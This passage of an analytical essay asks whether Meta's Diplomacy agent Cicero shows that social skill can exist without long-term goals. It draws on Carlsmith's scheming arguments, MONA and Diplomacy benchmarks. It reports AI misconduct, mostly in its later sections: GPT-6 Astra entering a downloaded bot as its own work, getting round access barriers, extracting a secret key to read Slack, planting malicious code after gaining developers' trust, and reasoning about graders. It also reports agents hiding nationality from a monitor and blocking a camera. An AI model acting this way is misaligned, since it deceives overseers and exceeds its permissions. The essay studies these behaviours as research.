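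Cicero's objective was still bounded by a single game. Other people had played the later games that made promises worth keeping, and those games were already over. Cicero would have made the same choice whether or not it would meet that ally again, because its inputs did not include that information.

### The period that training rewards

When an agent learns by trial and error, its behaviour also depends on the period over which training rewarded it for results. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, and distinguishes two meanings of "episode".

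The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural unit the developers choose, such as a game. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the results of an action. Anything that happens too late to affect the model's updates falls outside it. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter.

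The two can differ even in a simple task. Suppose that each day an agent can either take one point of reward or give ten points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. A standard policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, will teach the agent to take the point. Taking still earns more on a day that began with a gift of ten (11 points rather than ten), and the method doesn't credit the previous day's action for the gift.

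Other methods sometimes reward generosity across days. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the agent's reward on each step.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last time** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Defected last time** | −1 | −0.5 |

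Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The researchers trained the agents only on the current step's reward, so the agents should have learned to defect. They almost always did when trained with a simple policy-gradient method.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The agents then often cooperated, even though the rewards were the same. An agent that habitually cooperates benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it tends to be doing well when agents are selected for copying. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and with more frequent copying.

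Agents can also learn to cooperate without any copying. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that mostly repeats its last action tends to compare the reward of 0 for cooperating again with the −0.5 for defecting again. It therefore underrates the extra 0.5 that defecting would bring, whether it had just cooperated or defected.

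Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and "revealed" when the learner would learn to act on it with enough training. Their experiments show that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

The remedy was to move the agents between copies of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of each agent's cooperation went to another agent. This brought cooperation down to nearly the original level in most cases, though it stayed as high as 20% with small populations and very frequent copying. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the program better at predicting users' clicks, partly by changing the users' interests and which users stayed.

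In Cicero's self-play, the intuitive and incentivized episodes were probably the same. Each game started afresh, and the value estimates counted nothing after it ended. One game could affect later ones, because its moves became training data for the networks that played those later games. But the same networks controlled all seven powers, whose shares of the score always add up to 100%, so no change in play could raise the networks' average score across games.

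A different process could have rewarded Cicero for results beyond one game. If Meta had entered many versions of it in the same league for a year, under visible names, and kept copying those with the best recent scores, this would have favoured versions that happened to build a good reputation, even though each version's planner counted only the current game. The developers' choices between designs are a mild form of such selection. Carlsmith considers this kind of pressure much weaker than direct training.

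### Goals that outlast the episode

A model can also learn a goal that extends further in time than anything training rewarded. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over all time might do just as well in training, because it would also collect coins during those ten minutes.

Such a goal might arise because goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may have the goal of solving it at any time, including after the five minutes are up. It may also measure time in steps or words, so that a limit it learned in training doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours.

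Alternatively, training might favour a long-term goal because of the behaviour that goal produces. A model that understands its situation and wants something far in the future has a reason to earn high reward now, so that training doesn't change its goals before it can act on them.

The main argument against expecting a model to develop long-term goals is that training penalizes them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a problem gets a low score if it spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century.

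Carlsmith thinks models whose only goal is reward within the episode are less dangerous than models with longer-term goals. If AI systems would need at least six months to seize power, a model with a shorter episode has no reason to help, and it might report a plot if that earned it reward. This is less reassuring when episodes are longer, and an episode may not end where it seems to. A model whose goal is that nobody ever edits its recorded reward also has a reason to guard that record indefinitely.

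Cicero's design left little room for goals of this kind, because its networks supplied predictions to a formula that people had written. A faulty value function could make Cicero misjudge who was winning, but not make it aim for something other than the final score. Richelieu doesn't separate the goal from the predictions in this way. Its designers state the goal in words, and the language model may or may not pursue that goal.

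Carlsmith's definition also covers the habits Cicero borrows from people. Carlsmith counts a goal as staying within the episode if, in practice, the model doesn't care what happens afterwards. The goal of simply giving an honest answer meets this condition. So does Cicero's slight preference for acting as people do, even if people learned to act that way for the sake of later games.

### Training for one step at a time

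Developers can also shorten the incentivized episode on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did this to stop agents from learning plans in which an early step sets up a trick that earns undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected *V*(next situation),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect afterwards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

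*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*).

Here *A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can recognize their value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present situation.

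They compared the two methods on three tasks. The first two used a language model, and both methods received the same rewards for each step.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote very easy tests, then poor code that passed them | Earned less reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
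| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the invented loan data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, so the agent could gain a lot by getting information about nationality past the monitor. The ordinary agent did this through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and then rejecting applications with doubtful summaries.

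The source of the approval mattered. In another version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scored the result. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to it. Approval that depends on actual outcomes can restore the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

By this standard, Cicero's planner was not myopic. It searched one turn ahead, but it used the first formula with a value function learned from self-play, so it could choose a move for advantages that no person had foreseen. A MONA version would need experts to judge moves before seeing how the games turned out. Cicero's messages were closer to MONA, because the planner judged a message only by its effect on the current turn's orders. Any longer-term sense in Cicero's conversation came from people.

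MONA's main disadvantage is that an agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers.

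MONA removes an incentive for long-term plans, but Carlsmith describes how the approval it uses as reward might still give the model long-term goals. Suppose a company rewards a model for each action that its managers expect to increase long-term profit. If they judge well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. Its objective would then have no end date, even though training had rewarded it one step at a time.

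## Whether Cicero shows that social skill can stay bounded

Cicero's objective ended with the game, and Cicero still made allies. Someone who thinks useful AI can do without lasting goals might argue from this as follows:

1. Cicero had social and strategic skill.
2. That skill included making allies.
3. Cicero aimed at nothing beyond the end of the game.
4. So a system can have such skill, including skill at making allies, without lasting goals.
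5. So developers can build bounded AI services that do this kind of work in the world.

If the three claims about Cicero are true, the fourth follows, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. The claim about services also assumes that real-world work is enough like a game of Diplomacy for the example to apply.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

The idea of bounded services comes from Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler objects to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world, much as a person does. He starts from how companies develop AI, which is by building systems for particular tasks, such as translating a text. Each system delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. As companies automate AI development itself, they can produce new services faster and for more kinds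 of task, until the services together can do whatever a general agent could. Drexler argues that people therefore don't need such an agent to get the benefits of very capable AI, though he doesn't rule out that someone will build one.

He extends this to planning and advice. A planning service can propose several plans and leave the choice to people. Its developers can train it to give advice that would work if someone followed it, without training it to get the advice accepted.

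Negotiation fits this scheme badly because a negotiator's job is to change what other people do, whereas a translation service can do its job without influencing anyone's decisions. Cicero had a filter that discarded some draft messages because of how the recipient was likely to react. A negotiating service could give its own client neutral advice, but it can't be neutral toward the other parties. Cicero is useful to Drexler's case because it negotiated and still had a written objective and a definite end.

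### How much of the skill was social

Cicero's results in the league and in the 2024 study leave little doubt about its strategic skill, but its skill with allies is harder to establish. Diplodocus, which couldn't send messages, scored about as well against people in its own tournament as Cicero did in the league. If Cicero had won by tactics alone, its results would show only that a bounded system can move pieces well, which chess programs had shown long before.

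But the argument requires only that Cicero was somewhat competent at making allies, not that conversation accounted for most of its score. In the league, Cicero made about three-quarters as many coordinated support moves as the people it played.

Conversation may explain only a modest part of success for people too. Li and colleagues trained programs to predict whether a player would gain supply centres that year from the player's negotiation tactics. The programs were right about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers, even among players with the same number of centres. So a player could be somewhat worse than people at conversation and still beat most of them through better moves, which is roughly what Cicero did.

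The more serious gap is that Cicero couldn't invest in a relationship, because its planner put no value on goodwill beyond the current turn. People who think alliances require lasting goals are probably thinking of alliances that involve this kind of investment, so Cicero isn't a counterexample to their claim.

A player can have reason to help an ally without caring about anything after the game, though, because a favour in 1902 can still bring a benefit in 1905. Against other programs, DeepMind's tuned contract-breaking agent kept nearly all its contracts to avoid punishment, although its objective covered only the current game. Cicero lacked a longer plan within the game, and a planner that looked further ahead could have supplied one without an objective that extended beyond the game.

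Another objection is that Cicero copied its social habits from people who did have lasting relationships. Later work suggests that such habits are fairly easy to copy. Li and colleagues had three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies in 1,000 situations from human games. The models used the eight tactics in different proportions from people, and the one furthest from human style had been trained mainly on reasoning in mathematics and code. The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the sender went on to gain centres. This brought the models closer to human style, especially in building rapport, complimenting and apologising, but less so in reassuring people and giving personal opinions. The models wrote single replies and played no games, so the study can't show whether the copied style would help them gain centres.

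Someone using a negotiating service has little reason to care whether it worked out its good habits or copied them. The difference would matter in situations people have never faced, where there are no habits to copy. So Cicero supports the claim that skill doesn't require lasting goals, but mainly for social skills that people already have and have left records of.

### A bound that the designers built in

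Cicero's objective covered only the current game because its developers wrote it that way, and training could not have changed it. Cicero therefore shows that social skill can be useful in a system whose objective is limited to one game, but not that socially skilled systems tend to keep to such limits.

Cicero is good evidence against the claim that nothing could be good at making allies without caring about the future beyond its present task, though only within the limits of what Cicero could do. It is hardly evidence for or against the weaker claim that the kind of training that produces broad social skill will usually produce lasting goals too, because its own training could not produce goals of any kind. Carlsmith's worry about models whose goals outlast the training episode falls under the weaker claim, which is the one that matters for most current AI.

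A better test would be a system in which one network produces the dialogue, the plans and any goals. General language models are like this, and since 2025 researchers have had many of them play Diplomacy.

### Language models without a separate planner

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets an ordinary language model play the full game without special training. The program describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and relays messages and orders. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Unlike Cicero, these agents therefore have an explicit record of their alliances.

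In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

score = years survived + centres held + years remaining after an outright win.

Judging by the published scores, the researchers counted years from 1900, so a France that survived to 1925 got 25 points before counting any centres. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 with 40.6. The lowest score in the published ranking was 29.4, so the best models earned about 16 points on top of survival and the weakest about four. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and played against a weak opponent, so the scores don't show how they compare with people or how well newer models can play.

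The two leaders, o3 and Kimi-K2, differed in how the other powers regarded them. Players usually come to see a neighbour as an enemy as its army grows. But o3 stayed on better terms with its rivals than other models with armies of the same size, while Kimi-K2 was on much worse terms. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's friendships were holding it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. When they reran the test without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1.

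If that explanation is right, o3 behaved as though its alliances restrained it, even though no formula rewarded it for loyalty. But the evidence is weak. o3's lead changed by about 2.5 points, and the published p-values imply a standard error of nearly 2.8 for that change, so chance could easily account for it. Even if the change was real, conversation might have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hindered o3.

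*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect of the same kind when comparing games with and without negotiation among four agents. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's proposals that other players accepted.

| Model | Centres without talks | Centres with talks | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 67% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 48% |
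| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 41% |

OpenAI's o1 was the best at getting its proposals accepted, but it lost the most centres when negotiation was allowed. Yao and colleagues suggest that heavy social interaction disrupted its planning. Their figures fit this poorly, because o1's orders succeeded more often with negotiation than without it (85% against 70% for moves, and 83% against 44% for attacks). Perhaps o1 was too peaceful, since it sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, and no other model in the table sent more than about three.

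 A friendly manner can't be the whole explanation, though, because o1-preview also lost centres and was less peaceable than GPT-4o, which gained two.

Duffy and colleagues also measured the share of promises that models broke, which the table gives. Four models each played eight games as France. Another language model picked out the promises they made, and a second copy of that model judged whether France's next orders kept them.

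| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The researchers read this as a sign that models understand what a promise would make them give up, since they mostly keep the promises that require little sacrifice. The difficulty of the orders could also explain it. Supporting another power is one of the hardest orders to write correctly, and the researchers found that models' support orders were often invalid. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes. Neutrality only requires a model to leave another power alone, which it can do by accident. The researchers published no promise-keeping rates for o3, so its good standing with its rivals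 doesn't show that it was honest with them.

In another experiment, Mistral-Small played six powers that all regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one phase of negotiation to change their minds. Lies won over a power 11% of the time. Both lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked 31% of the time. So a model can win some goodwill within a single turn, at least from a small, unwarned model.

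These players got their goals largely from their instructions. When the researchers replaced their plain instructions with very aggressive ones, Devstral-Small's win rate as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. A developer who gives a language model a bounded goal in words relies on the model to adopt that goal and no other. Diplomacy is a poor test of whether the model does so, because a model that can only send messages and orders can't act outside the game.

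### A bounded contest without bounded means

A model that can write and run programs has more ways to win. StarSkirmish is a fan-run contest in which language models write programs, called bots, to play the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. Each model had an hour to write its bot. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that on 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released the month before, was struggling against bots that people had written. It then downloaded Stardust, one of the best of these, and entered it in place of its own bot. It passed the program off as its own work, according to *GPT-6 Astra devait créer un bot StarCraft* (Lausson, 2026). The contest's creator, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

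IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports a debate about whether downloading a bot was rule-breaking or resourcefulness. Kotzer mentions no rule against it, but the task was to write a bot, and entering someone else's defeats the purpose of the task. The word "frustrated" in Kotzer's title comes from an onlooker. A simpler explanation than frustration is that Astra had the task of winning and a strong bot was available.

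This is a single case, but it shows that having a short-term goal is different from having limited reach, which the argument about services treats as the same thing. Nothing in the reports suggests that Astra had a goal that extended past the end of the contest. Its goal may have been as short-term as Cicero's, yet it went outside the contest to achieve it, which Cicero had no means of doing. Some of the safety of a bounded service therefore comes from limits on what it can reach, and a short-term goal doesn't supply those limits.

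OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, contains more cases of this kind. In one test, when Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error during office work, it looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of these for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's 34, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

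The monitor had a higher level for actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan, but it didn't assign that level to either model. As far as anyone could tell, Astra overreached to finish its task. But the monitor relied on Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that this reasoning revealed misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models.

The case most relevant to Cicero comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests OpenAI describes in the same document. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects to solve the challenges. It invented identities to deceive the developers, and it made useful contributions to one project to gain their trust before submitting malicious code. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions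 didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

Cicero couldn't build trust now in order to exploit it later, but Astra did so for a single challenge. This strengthens the claim that social skill doesn't require lasting goals, since a system can apparently cultivate people for a task that will soon be over. It also makes the claim less comforting, because one reason to worry about agents with lasting goals is that they would cultivate people who might be useful to them, and an agent with a short task may do so too. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior.

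### Reasoning about the grader

Anyone can check where Cicero's objective ends by reading the formula. Researchers have to infer Astra's goals from its behaviour and written reasoning, and both are less informative if the model is thinking about who is watching.

OpenAI calls it *verbalized metagaming* when a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, instead of only working on the task. *Oversight gaming* is the narrower case in which acting on that reasoning undermines what the test was meant to measure. For example, a model might leave a tempting target alone because it has guessed that the target is a trap. A second language model labels both behaviours by reading the first model's reasoning, so OpenAI warns that the labels don't establish what caused the behaviour.

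Astra metagamed more than Sol in some tests and less in others. Metagaming rose slightly during training, by amounts that varied with the data. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests and found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

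The awareness doesn't explain all of Astra's good results. When OpenAI counted only the coding tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

A model's thinking about the grader doesn't show how far ahead its goals extend. A model that wants only a high score on the present task has reason to think about the grader, and so does a model in Carlsmith's scenario, which behaves well in training to protect a goal it means to pursue later. Sometimes the cause may be innocent. In one very hard cybersecurity test, Astra's metagaming was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. The findings do show that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a general model's goals are bounded, whereas nobody needed such a test to know that Cicero's were.

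### When the same people meet again

Even a service with limited goals and reach may do badly in ordinary business, because most dealings repeat. Cicero's opponents couldn't recognise it in the next game, but a supplier knows which company broke its word last month.

Suppose a company sends a new agent to each monthly negotiation with the same supplier. This month's deal is worth 100 to the company if the agent keeps its promise and 130 if the agent breaks it. If cheated, the supplier stops dealing with the company, which then loses five more deals worth 100 each. An agent that counts only the present deal will break the promise to gain 30, and the company will lose 500 in later deals.

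One reply is that the agent doesn't have to care about later months, because the company does. The company is the agent's *principal*, the party on whose behalf it acts, and it can account for later months in the agent's score. If it deducts 500 for a broken promise, keeping the promise is worth 100 to the agent and breaking it is worth −370. The agent then protects the company's reputation without having any goal that extends beyond the deal. The deduction serves the same purpose as the overseer's approval in MONA. The supplier is also trusting the company, which it can hold responsible by refusing to deal with it or taking it to court, whereas no one was responsible in this way for Cicero's promises.

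The company can also let its agents keep records. An agent could read notes on how the supplier behaved last year, as Richelieu does with its memory of earlier games, and still treat this month's deal as its whole task.

This works only as far as the company can say in advance what damages trust. A broken delivery date is easy to define, but a broken promise to be a good partner is not, and Cicero's designers had the same trouble when they tried to make its messages honest. If the company deducts points only for broken promises that the supplier notices, it also gives the agent a reason to hide them, even within a single deal.

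A stronger reply is that competition will favour longer assignments. A company that sets the value of every concession in advance can't benefit from an investment that its managers didn't think of. A rival might let one agent manage the whole relationship with a customer for a year and reward it based on the year's profit. That agent could discover that a small favour in March brings a large order in October. If the rival earns more, other companies will copy the arrangement, whether or not anyone has decided that agents should have longer-term goals.

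Developers already sell agents without a natural stopping point. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", which it describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". An always-on agent may still treat each request as a separate task, so the product is not evidence of lasting goals. But dots have no fixed endpoint like the end of 1908 in Cicero's games, and their developers have to decide where each task stops.

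A year-long assignment is still bounded, so competition of this kind doesn't refute the claim that social skill can exist without unlimited goals. But such a long bound is less useful, because the agent has reason throughout the year to gain influence over the supplier, resist replacement and hide its mistakes. Drexler's services would remain competitive if companies could get most of the benefit from short assignments, with people deciding how much weight to give future goodwill. Cicero's league doesn't show whether they could, because its games lasted less than two hours and no version of Cicero with a longer horizon took part.
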